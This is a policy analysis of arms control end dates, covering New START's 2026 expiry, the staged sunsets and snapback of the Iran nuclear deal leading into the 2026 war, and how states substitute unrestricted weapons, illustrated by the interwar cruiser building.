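Trump called this record a gross violation of the treaty. The charge is fair for inspections and data, which Russia withheld for years, but the public findings don't support it for the numerical limits.

As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, Russia did not abandon the limits themselves as the treaty neared its end, contrary to what the end-game argument predicts. Russia may have been unable to expand much. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. But Russia could have exceeded 1,550 warheads without new missiles by loading more onto the ones it already had, so production delays are only a partial explanation.

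### The offer to keep the limits

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after expiry if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me". On 20 January 2026, about two weeks before the treaty expired, Lavrov said that diplomats had held no talks on the expiry, according to The Washington Times (2026). On the day the treaty ended, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a modernised replacement.

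Accounts differ on whether Washington ever gave Putin an answer. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis writes in *The 700 Club* (2026) that it never formally did. Kristensen and colleagues cite a statement by Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, rejecting the offer after the treaty expired. Press reports also described an informal agreement to keep the limits for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal, and on 17 February Yeaw said he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

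Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, defends Trump's decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, arguing that Russia had violated the treaty for years and was offering limits without any verification. But the United States had already gone without inspections for almost six years and without Russian data for three, so accepting the offer would not have worsened verification. It would also have kept a political commitment in place while the two sides negotiated.

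### What each side has deployed since

Both countries can add warheads without building new missiles. The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and from Kristensen and colleagues.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| Submarine-launched missiles | About 400 to 500 more, or 800 to 900 at full load | About 200 to 300 more | Months |
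| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more | Up to several years |

Experts disagree on who would gain. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told Congress that Russia could sprint ahead if the United States started adding warheads. CNA (2019), an American research organisation that studied what would happen if the treaty lapsed, concluded that neither side could significantly change the balance if the other responded. Both judgements could be right if Russia moved faster at first and the United States later caught up.

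There is little public evidence of what either side has done. On 10 February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles onto some submarines. It called them ICBMs, which are land-based missiles, and gave no numbers. The timing is also odd, since the money for reopening submarine tubes was for work after 1 March, and the Federation of American Scientists expected the job to take several months, if not years. The report may refer to planning, or to extra warheads on missiles already aboard.

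Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed in March 2026. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 in February. Both numbers exceed New START's limit of 1,550, but they don't show a build-up after the treaty, because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead.

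That difference doesn't fully explain the Russian figure. The estimate includes 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine-launched ones, or 1,596 before counting any bombers. Kristensen and colleagues still judge that Russia appears to remain below the old limits, and an excess of a few dozen is too small to mean much in an estimate of this kind.

Russia also announced a successful Sarmat test on 12 May 2026, the first known in four years, but a test does not add to the deployed force.

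Warheads added to submarines would be especially hard to detect. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Lewis and Aaron Stein said they expected American submarines to go to sea with more warheads, and pointed out that the Russians wouldn't know.

### Limits, inspections and data

New START provided binding limits, inspections and a regular supply of data, and the parties lost them at different times.

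| What ended | When | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 2020 | Data, notifications, satellites and binding limits |
| Russian data and notifications | February to March 2023 | Satellites, binding limits and Russia's promise to observe them |
| Some American notifications and telemetry | June 2023 | The same |
| Binding limits | February 2026 | Satellites and Russia's conditional promise |

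In practice, expiry in 2026 therefore ended only the legal limits, although it also removed the legal basis for restoring the treaty's other provisions. The limits could still hold informally for years if both governments see no reason to exceed them. Kristensen and colleagues note that Putin will consider in 2027 whether to continue the voluntary limits.

CNA predicted that without inspections and data, intelligence agencies would spend more on watching the other side's forces and still have less confidence in their conclusions, which would encourage worst-case planning. A military that believes its rival might have added 300 warheads may add its own, even if the rival has added none.

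Negotiators of a successor would also have to start from poorer information. When Lewis proposed a new limit in November 2026, he had to use totals from September 2022 for the deployed strategic forces that New START covered. Figures for Russia's nuclear weapons as a whole also differ. Hours before a summit in November 2026, Trump told a journalist that Russia had 3,800. The head of US Strategic Command had said about 4,600 in March, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 4,400. New START's data would not have resolved this disagreement, because these figures include weapons that the treaty never counted.

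The parties have also lost agreed definitions. Lewis and Stein point out that Putin's offer covered the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions. They argue, for example, that Russia's deployment of the Oreshnik missile in Belarus violated New START, which banned deploying strategic weapons abroad. Kristensen and Korda classify the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, a class the treaty didn't cover. Without a commission where they can dispute such cases, each government can decide for itself what counts towards a voluntary limit.

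Some of this was avoidable. Data exchanges ended before the limits did, but CNA had suggested in 2019 that the two countries could keep exchanging data twice a year even without a treaty. It also proposed a form of remote inspection in which one side would choose a missile and the other would uncover its front section, keeping the warheads shrouded, for a satellite to photograph.

### The weapons and the country left out

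American officials defended the decision to let New START expire mainly by pointing to what it didn't cover. Yeaw divided each of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals into strategic and shorter-range forces and complained that the treaty covered "two blocks out of six". Fox News (2026) reports that DiNanno said an extension wouldn't have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. By these accounts, the United States no longer preferred the existing limits to none, a preference the end-game model assumes.

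Russia's new weapons partly support the complaint. In October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and claimed that it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably still several years from deployment. Russia has also developed the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range. New START covered neither weapon, though both could strike the same kinds of targets as the missiles it limited.

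Estimates of Russia's short-range warheads have wide margins of error, but they do not support the idea that Russia responded to a cap on long-range warheads by building many more short-range ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 short-range warheads. US estimates have fallen from 2,000–4,000 about fifteen years ago to "up to 2,000" now. Five years ago, US Strategic Command predicted a large increase, but it has not happened, and in March 2026 the State Department reported no sign of one. Russia does have an advantage in short-range weapons, but that advantage predates the treaty.

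China's arsenal, by contrast, has grown quickly. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2026, and he expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Beijing refuses to join disarmament talks because its forces are still much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia says any wider agreement should cover Britain and France, but Washington has long rejected this.

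In May 2026, Trump raised with Xi Jinping the idea of a cap on US, Russian and Chinese warheads and said Xi had responded positively, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on the US government's wish to use its capacity to add warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026).

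Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply.

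Lewis considers the promise of a dialogue the only new element. Daryl Kimball disagrees in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), noting that the three countries already belong to a five-power nuclear dialogue, which began in 2010 and has produced no tangible results on arms control. The Shenzhen text is also weaker than the same five powers' 2022 declaration, which called a world without nuclear weapons their ultimate goal.

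Lewis proposes that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The last declared totals are 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, and he estimates about 492 for China, or about 642 if it loads every silo. None of them would have to make cuts, and they could count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite. The pledge would be narrower than New START because it would not limit warheads, so it would still allow most of the quick increases available to the United States and Russia.

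### Expiry or Ukraine?

Relations between Washington and Moscow deteriorated as New START approached its end, so it's hard to separate their effects. Russia closed its sites to inspectors eighteen months after the parties used the treaty's only extension, which fits the end-game argument.

The war in Ukraine is still the better explanation for the loss of inspections and data. Russia closed its sites to inspectors six months after it invaded Ukraine and suspended its participation six months later, with three years of the treaty left. It cited the war both times. That may have been a pretext, but agreements and contacts with no end date suffered too. In November 2023, Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has no end date. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

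START I, New START's predecessor, expired in December 2009, fourteen months before New START entered into force. Lewis recounts that as the expiry approached, the White House suggested that both governments promise to stay within the old limits until they had a new treaty. Moscow declined, partly because foreign inspectors could enter only under a ratified treaty. But the two governments were already negotiating New START, and they signed it four months after START I ended. The expiry date didn't prevent them from agreeing on a successor when both wanted one.

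The end date did matter for the legal limits, because it let them expire in 2026 without either country withdrawing. But Trump might well have withdrawn from a permanent treaty, as he did from the INF Treaty in 2019.

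## Limits that lapse in stages: the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had a series of end dates from 2020 to 2041, whereas New START's limits all ended on one day. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiated it with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the other governments agreed to lift sanctions.

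The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. Six days after the negotiators finished, the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The resolution set out how the older UN sanctions would end and added separate restrictions on arms and missiles.

### Two clocks

The Security Council's restrictions last a set number of years from Adoption Day, when the deal took effect, and most of the nuclear limits last a set number of years from Implementation Day, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives these dates as 18 October 2015 and 16 January 2016.

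The table combines the resolution's text with The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and Fordow is an underground Iranian enrichment plant.

| Date | What was due to end | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms | 5 years |
| October 2023 | UN measures on ballistic missiles and missile technology | 8 years |
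| 2024 | First limits on making and testing advanced centrifuges | 8 to 8½ years |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the right to restore UN sanctions quickly | 10 years |
| January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium; most other limits on advanced ones | 10 years |
| January 2031 | Caps on enrichment (3.67%) and on the stockpile (300 kg); bans on enrichment at Fordow and on separating plutonium | 15 years |
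| January 2036 | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| January 2041 | IAEA monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years |

(The Iran Primer puts the resolution's expiry in January 2026, but the text counts ten years from Adoption Day, which gives 18 October 2025.)

Under this schedule, Iran could start enriching uranium faster in 2026, and could start enriching it to higher levels and stockpiling more of it in 2031. Inspectors would continue to monitor its centrifuge workshops until 2036 and its uranium mines until 2041.

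Sanctions relief also came in stages. The first and largest part came on Implementation Day, and the European Union and the United States were to lift more sanctions after eight years. That second stage could come early if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The same conclusion would have ended the missile measures early, but not the enrichment caps.

Several of Iran's obligations had no end date. Iran promised never to "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons or do work that could help it design a nuclear explosive. It also agreed to send abroad all spent fuel from its redesigned reactor at Arak, which closed off the most obvious source of plutonium for as long as the reactor ran.

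Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and to seek its ratification by October 2023. Ratification would have made the protocol permanent, according to Davenport (2017) in *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*. But Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015) point out in *Parsing the Iran Deal* that Iran only had to start the ratification process and was not explicitly required to finish it.

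### How long a bomb's worth of uranium would take

Iran's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to turn that uranium into a weapon. Perkovich and colleagues cite a US government estimate that before the deal, breakout time was two to three months. The deal would extend it to twelve months and keep it there for ten years.

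The estimate depends on how much enrichment work the centrifuges can do in a year, and on how much of the work Iran has already done on the uranium in its stockpile. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). To make P kg of uranium at concentration p from F kg at concentration f, leaving W kg of waste at concentration w, a plant must do

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

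Suppose a bomb needs 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and a first-generation centrifuge does 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, Iran would need about 5,400 SWU. Using the permitted stockpile of 300 kg (a weight that includes the fluorine in the uranium gas) would save about 950 SWU. With 5,060 centrifuges, the remaining work would take about a year.

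The next table shows what could happen as the caps lapsed if Iran replaced its centrifuges with the same number of machines, each five times as powerful.

| Situation | Work left for one bomb | Centrifuge output per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All caps in force | 4,400 SWU | 4,550 SWU | 12 months |
| After January 2026, with the more powerful machines | 4,400 SWU | 22,800 SWU | 10 weeks |
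| After January 2031, with at least 1,250 kg of 3.67% material as well | 1,500 SWU | 22,800 SWU | 3 weeks |

These figures are rough. The same method gives about one month for the 19,000 centrifuges and 10,000 kg stockpile that Iran had before the deal, while the official estimate was two to three months. The method leaves out idle machines and the time needed to rearrange their piping, so the ratios between the rows are more reliable than the times. Breakout time is also a poor guide to the risk from a secret plant, which is why monitoring centrifuge parts mattered.

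### The case against the end dates

Rex Tillerson, Trump's first secretary of state, said in September 2017 that one could "almost set the countdown clock" to the day Iran resumed its weapons programme. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted the sunset clause removed.

1. The limits that keep breakout time long end in 2026 and 2031.
2. Iran can comply until then, collect the sanctions relief and go on developing better centrifuges within the rules.
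3. Afterwards it can lawfully build as large an enrichment programme as it likes.
4. With a programme of that size, it could produce material for a bomb before anyone could stop it.
5. By then the UN sanctions will be gone, along with the quick way of restoring them.

If all five are true, the deal delays an Iranian bomb without preventing one, and pays Iran for the delay.

Davenport objects that Tillerson and Netanyahu spoke as if the whole deal had one end date, when its bans on nuclear weapons and on design work were permanent. She is right about the text, but the critics were worried about Iran's capacity, and a permanent promise does not lengthen breakout time. The ban on design work is the more useful of the two bans, because Iran could not excuse such work as research for conventional weapons. Korb (2018) adds that expiry dates are normal in arms control, but he overstates this by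 claiming that all earlier US nuclear agreements had them. The ABM and INF treaties did not.

Defenders of the deal can accept that Iran might wait out the limits and still argue that the delay is worthwhile. For ten years Iran would be further from a bomb than it was in 2015, and Perkovich and colleagues count the avoidance of war among the deal's likely benefits. *US Iran Negotiations Pivot on Length of Nuclear Suspension* (2026), a news analysis republished by ABS News Service, notes that sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy have all delayed Iran's progress. Iran has taken longer to reach a bomb than almost any other country that seriously tried, including North Korea and Pakistan.

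The critics' strongest argument is that Iran could lawfully expand enrichment, because the NPT sets no ceiling on civilian enrichment. The JCPOA's preface calls for growth at a "reasonable pace" and in line with "practical needs", but Perkovich and colleagues found it unclear how anyone would judge or enforce this.

Inspection is a better answer to the fear of a sudden dash for a bomb, but it only helps if governments have time to act on what inspectors find. The IAEA could detect cheating at a declared plant with high confidence, and its monitoring of uranium mines and centrifuge workshops would outlast the enrichment caps. However, a breakout time of three weeks would leave governments very little time to respond. At an undeclared site, a dispute over access could last up to 24 days even under the JCPOA's special procedure, which was due to end in 2031.

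The parties could also have negotiated an extension. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed with Trump that the deal was "not sufficient" and wanted to build on it. *Iran After Sunset*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the JCPOA and the NPT together already provided a framework for extending a key part of the controls. Iran would have wanted something in return. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that any addendum would have to be "an addendum on everything".

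Defenders also doubted that Iran would have signed permanent limits. This was hard to prove in 2015, but the negotiations of 2026 provide better evidence.

### How snapback worked

The governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure of winning a future Security Council vote on new sanctions. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains the unusual solution, known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

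Russia could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback the United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution needed to keep the old ones lifted. A government was supposed to use the JCPOA's complaints procedure of up to 35 days before invoking snapback, so the whole process would take at least 65 days.

Snapback was too blunt for minor violations because it restored six resolutions at once, and Iran had declared it would treat any such step as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Perkovich and colleagues also expected that countries doing business with Iran would grow reluctant to bring sanctions back.

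The right to use snapback was due to expire with the resolution in October 2025. Using it before then would restore the old sanctions with no fixed end date and cancel the Council's plan to close the Iranian file. Otherwise, the sanctions would end permanently. An undecided government therefore had a strong reason to act just before the deadline.

### The missing missiles

The JCPOA does not limit ballistic missiles. Its negotiators traded nuclear limits for relief from nuclear sanctions and mostly left other issues out. Korb defends this as normal American practice, noting that President Carter did not abandon the ABM Treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Including missiles would also have required more concessions to Iran, because its neighbours have them too.

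The Security Council dealt with missiles separately, and more weakly than before. In Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, it had decided that Iran "shall not" carry out any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Under Resolution 2231, Iran "is called upon" not to carry out activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering such weapons, according to a Washington Institute table of UN measures.

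Both changes favoured Iran. "Shall not" creates a legal duty, while "called upon" is normally read as an appeal. The resolution itself marks the difference, since it says that states "shall comply" with most of its arms and trade restrictions but are only "called upon to comply" with the paragraph on Iran's missile activity. The word "designed" also makes a violation harder to prove, because a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead may have been built for a conventional one. (Transfers of missile technology were under tighter control. Until October 2023 they needed the Council's approval in advance.)

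The missile paragraph was also not part of the JCPOA, which a footnote in the deal makes explicit. Snapback required a failure to carry out JCPOA commitments, so a missile test alone could not justify it.

Iran continued to test ballistic missiles and developed space rockets, a technology that also helps with long-range missiles. Valerie Lincy of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, quoted by The Iran Primer, says that Iran "long flouted" the UN restrictions by testing, using and transferring missiles and drones. But Iran had a missile programme before 2015, and this record doesn't show that it moved money from centrifuges to missiles because of the deal. Missiles could also deliver a nuclear bomb, so they are more than a substitute for one.

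The omission still damaged the deal, because it gave opponents a complaint that Iran could not resolve by complying. By late 2017 inspectors and the other parties judged that Iran was complying, and Davenport reports that Trump therefore focused on the deal's omissions and end dates. In January 2018 he renewed the waiver of US sanctions but said he would not do so again unless the deal was changed. Korb lists three complaints: the limits were temporary, Iran was testing missiles and supporting terrorist groups, and the IAEA could not freely choose which military sites to inspect. Trump withdrew from the deal in May.

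Trump's later position makes it doubtful that missiles were decisive. The memorandum he agreed with Iran in June 2026 doesn't mention them either. According to CBS News' *Here's how Trump's memo of understanding with Iran compares to the Obama nuclear deal*, he said it was "okay" for Iran to have missiles in proportion to its neighbours.

### From the first breaches to the war

Iran began to exceed the JCPOA's limits in July 2019, fourteen months after the United States withdrew from the deal. Three years later the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the programme was "galloping ahead" and that his inspectors had "very limited visibility" of it.

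The arms embargo still expired on schedule in October 2020, as did the missile measures in October 2023. Lincy expected the end of the missile measures to have little immediate effect, because Iran had been ignoring them and many of the people and companies on the sanctions list had moved on or were using fronts. She thought the longer-term harm would come from the signal it sent. The United States and the European Union were supposed to remove more sanctions on the day the missile measures expired, but neither did.

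Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Security Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned a month later, three weeks before the right to restore them would have expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. In the European view, the stronger missile ban of 2010 also came back into force.

By then Iran had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which the Irish Times puts at 440 kg. On the assumptions above, enriching 60% uranium to 90% requires only about 60 SWU per bomb, roughly 1% of the work required from natural uranium. On those assumptions, 440 kg would also be enough for about nine bombs. The number of working centrifuges matters much less once a country has such a stockpile.

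On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began to attack Iran. Two days earlier, according to The Irish Times, Iranian negotiators had offered to dilute the 60% uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision. In June the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that made this dilution the minimum and left the rest to 60 days of talks. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. According to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), the nuclear talks had narrowed a week before the memorandum to enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections.

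Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says that fighting resumed 15 days into the truce, and in November he declared the memorandum "no longer on the table" (The Asian Age, *Iran FM Araghchi Sets Terms for US Deal, Rejects 'Any Agreement'*). In September, Iran had proposed a seven-day plan that would have reopened the Strait of Hormuz before turning to the nuclear programme (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Offers 7-Day Plan To End Conflict, Open Hormuz, Restart Peace Talks*, 2026).

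In mid-November the two sides had paused without reaching a settlement. The United States was blockading Iran, and Iran refused to readmit inspectors while the war continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Even the location of the stockpile was uncertain. CBS News reported in June that most of it was probably under rubble from American airstrikes in 2025. Western officials told Khaleej Times that a "significant portion" was probably inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near the Natanz enrichment plant.

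### Five years, twenty years or forever

In 2026, negotiators were soon arguing about end dates again, this time for a complete halt in enrichment, whereas the JCPOA had allowed Iran to enrich at a low level.

| When | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| February, Geneva | – | A halt of up to five years, or close to it |
| April, Islamabad | 20 years | A "single digit" number of years; up to five, in other accounts |
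| May | – | A counterproposal without a 15-year halt |
| June | 15 to 20 years, then civilian enrichment only, "forever" | Enrichment left to later talks |
| November | Written guarantees that enrichment will not resume | Not planning to suspend or reduce enrichment |

The April positions come from Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) and from an ABS News Service analysis, which also describes the February offer. The source for May is AzerNEWS's *Iran rejects 15-year uranium enrichment freeze in proposal to US*, which relays an Iranian news agency's report. Trump gave his June terms to *The New York Times*, according to CBS News. The November entries rest on Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, which relays the account of a single unnamed source, and on an Iranian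 spokesman's statement in Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). The spokesman was responding to reports of a Qatari-Pakistani plan to cap enrichment at 3.67%, the limit set by the JCPOA.

After six weeks of war, the United States' opening position in Islamabad was still a temporary limit, a 20-year suspension. According to ABS News Service, a suspension would let Iran say it had not given up its right under the NPT to make nuclear fuel. The US position supports the claim by the 2015 deal's defenders that no agreement without time limits was available then, but doesn't prove it, because Iran may have been more willing to make concessions before the United States left that deal and bombed the country.

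Critics of the JCPOA immediately objected to the proposed 20-year pause. Mark Dubowitz, the head of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, wrote that "a 20-year moratorium is a sunset provision" and that the ban must be permanent, according to QOSHE's copy of *US proposed 20-year pause on Iran's nuclear program in Pakistan talks* (2026). Trump then disowned the figure, telling the *New York Post* "I don't like the 20 years" in an interview reported by Torre News' *Twenty-year Iran uranium enrichment moratorium not enough* (2026).

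Robert Malley, who helped negotiate the JCPOA, took the opposite view. He thought a halt of even a few years would be better than the JCPOA's terms because it would stop enrichment completely. The two are closer than he suggests, since a five-year halt from April 2026 would have ended in 2031, the same year as the JCPOA's caps on enrichment and stockpiles. Iran was offering a stricter limit for the time left on the JCPOA's schedule.

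Negotiators failed to reach a full agreement in April and turned to a temporary memorandum because they disagreed about the stockpile and the length of the halt, according to Reuters' *Iran-US talks turn to interim deal amid rifts over nuclear work* (2026). This fits Fearon's argument that states hold out longer when a deal will last longer, although the dispute over the stockpile might have been enough to block agreement.

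In November, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. This was his main complaint, and it had little to do with end dates. After the events of 2018 and 2026, Iran has reason to doubt that any American promise will last its full written term.

### An untested schedule

The critics predicted that Iran would comply, wait for the limits to lapse and then expand. Iran complied until the United States left the deal and expanded afterwards, while the main limits were still years from expiry. Nobody can say whether it would otherwise have built a large programme in 2026, waited until 2031 or accepted an extension. Neither its early compliance nor its later build-up therefore shows whether the critics were right.

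Only the arms embargo and the missile measures expired, and they are a poor test of what happens when limits lapse. Iran had often ignored the missile rules, and the wider deal had already broken down.

A sunset clause can shorten an agreement if one party comes under a government that finds the end date unacceptable. The United States left the Iran deal almost eight years before the centrifuge cap was due to lapse, and gave the end dates as one of its reasons. How much they contributed is unclear, since Trump had other objections and had promised during his campaign to tear up the deal.

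The end date on snapback probably affected what governments did. Iran had been in breach since 2019, yet the Europeans waited six years and then acted with three weeks to spare. Worsening relations with Iran in 2025 may also have contributed. But an enforcement power that expires gives its holders a reason to use it while they can, even if they value the threat more than the sanctions.

If everyone had kept to the JCPOA, the centrifuge cap would have ended by November 2026, and breakout time would have been falling. Iran would still have been limited to 300 kg of uranium at 3.67%, with inspectors in its plants, until 2031. Instead, it had about 440 kg at 60% and no inspectors. This is strong evidence that keeping the temporary deal would have been better than abandoning it. It doesn't show that a temporary deal is better than a permanent one, because the parties never had a permanent one.

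## What states build when a treaty leaves room

Iran kept building missiles under the 2015 deal, but no evidence shows that it funded them with money saved on centrifuges. Substitution is easier to study in older treaties because governments have since opened many of their files, so historians can often check what a navy or an air force was planning before negotiations began.

### What makes a good substitute

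A government that accepts a cap on one weapon frees up the money, engineers and factories it had meant to use. Whether another weapon can make up the loss depends on how far the two serve the same purpose and how much the second costs for the same effect. Legislators also have to vote to fund the substitute, and it has to be ready soon enough to matter, since one that takes fifteen years to develop is little help under a ten-year treaty.

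Suppose a government has a budget of 100, and each unit of money buys one unit of military value from system A. A treaty then caps A at 40 and leaves system B unrestricted.

| What happens to the other 60 | Value from A | Value from B | Total | Real cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, all spent on A | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Spent on B, worth 0.8 per unit of cost | 40 | 48 | 88 | 12 |
| Spent on B, worth 0.2 per unit of cost | 40 | 12 | 52 | 48 |
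| Not spent | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The treaty is the same in the last three rows, and an inspector would find the same 40 units of A each time.

More generally, let M be the budget, C the cap, s the value of B per unit of cost, and f the share of the freed money that goes to B. The government ends up with

C + s·f·(M − C),

and the real cut is (1 − s·f)(M − C). Because s and f multiply, a close substitute that parliament won't fund undoes as little of the treaty as a useless one with lavish funding. If B is worth 0.8 but gets only half of the freed money, the total is 64.

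Suppose that B gets all the money but needs five years of development. Under a ten-year treaty, the government has 40 for the first five years and 88 for the next five. Under a five-year treaty, it never has more than 40, and it may not develop B at all if it can soon go back to A. Short treaties are therefore harder to get round in this way, which is a modest argument for end dates.

In the example, B is always worse value than A, because a government that got more from B would have bought it without a treaty. So the cap can't raise the total as long as the budget stays the same. But officers who dislike a treaty may demand extra money for B in return for supporting it. If the budget rises to 130, the government gets 40 from A and 72 from B, for a total of 112, which is more than it had before it signed.

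In a real case, the first thing to check is whether the programme in B is older than the treaty. If it is, the government presumably wanted it anyway, though the treaty may still have expanded it or sped it up.

### Cruisers, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the battleship and carrier tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and halted battleship building for ten years with few exceptions. Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991) recounts that the American plan behind the treaty set the main battle fleets at about half the size that the US Navy's General Board, a committee of senior officers, had first proposed. Cruisers, the next size down, could each displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

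The General Board ranked the big new type of cruiser second only to the battleship, and the Japanese navy wanted it for the battle line. It was still far from a perfect substitute, because a cruiser could not fight a battleship on equal terms. None of the three largest navies had a modern ship of this type in 1922.

| | Heavy (8-inch gun) cruisers by 1927 | Limit in the London treaty of 1930 |
|---|---|---|
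| United States | 2 laid down, of 8 authorised | 18 |
| British Empire | 13 building | 15 |
| Japan | 8 building or projected | 12 |

The figures for 1927 are Braisted's. President Calvin Coolidge counted differently, telling reporters that five of the eight American ships were under construction, according to the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926* (1926).

Navies would have built large cruisers without the treaty. Britain already had the Hawkins class, which carried 7.5-inch guns and displaced just under 10,000 tons. American designers had spent two years on a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns before the conference met. The limits the negotiators chose suited both countries.

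The treaty changed how the ships were designed. Once 10,000 tons was the maximum, everyone built to it, and designers had to fit everything within that limit. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, complained in 1930 that the heavy cruiser was "an artificial type", because the General Board's demands for speed and 8-inch guns had left too little weight for protection. A navy free to build a 12,000-ton cruiser could have had the speed and guns as well as enough protection.

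Governments saved much of the money that battleships would have cost. Roger Dingman, in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes finance ministers slashing defence budgets in the five years after the treaty. Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers in 1924 but at first funded only two. Britain spent more freely and laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. In the example's table, the Americans began near the bottom row, with f close to zero.

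The U.S. State Department said in a 1927 telegram that it was "only to be expected" that competition would move from battleships to the ships the treaty left free, but denied that competitive building had begun. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, a later history, however, describes a construction race in these ships, which the next round of talks failed to halt.

Coolidge had called for those talks, on "the classes of vessels not covered by that treaty", in his *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* of February 1927. Delegates from Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva that summer. The Americans proposed a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain. The British wanted 70 or more cruisers to patrol their trade routes, a fleet the Americans estimated at 600,000 tons. The British also wanted most of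 the cruisers to be small, while the Americans, who had few overseas bases, wanted large ships with a long range. The conference collapsed in August. Hall (1982) places the low point of Anglo-American relations in its aftermath.

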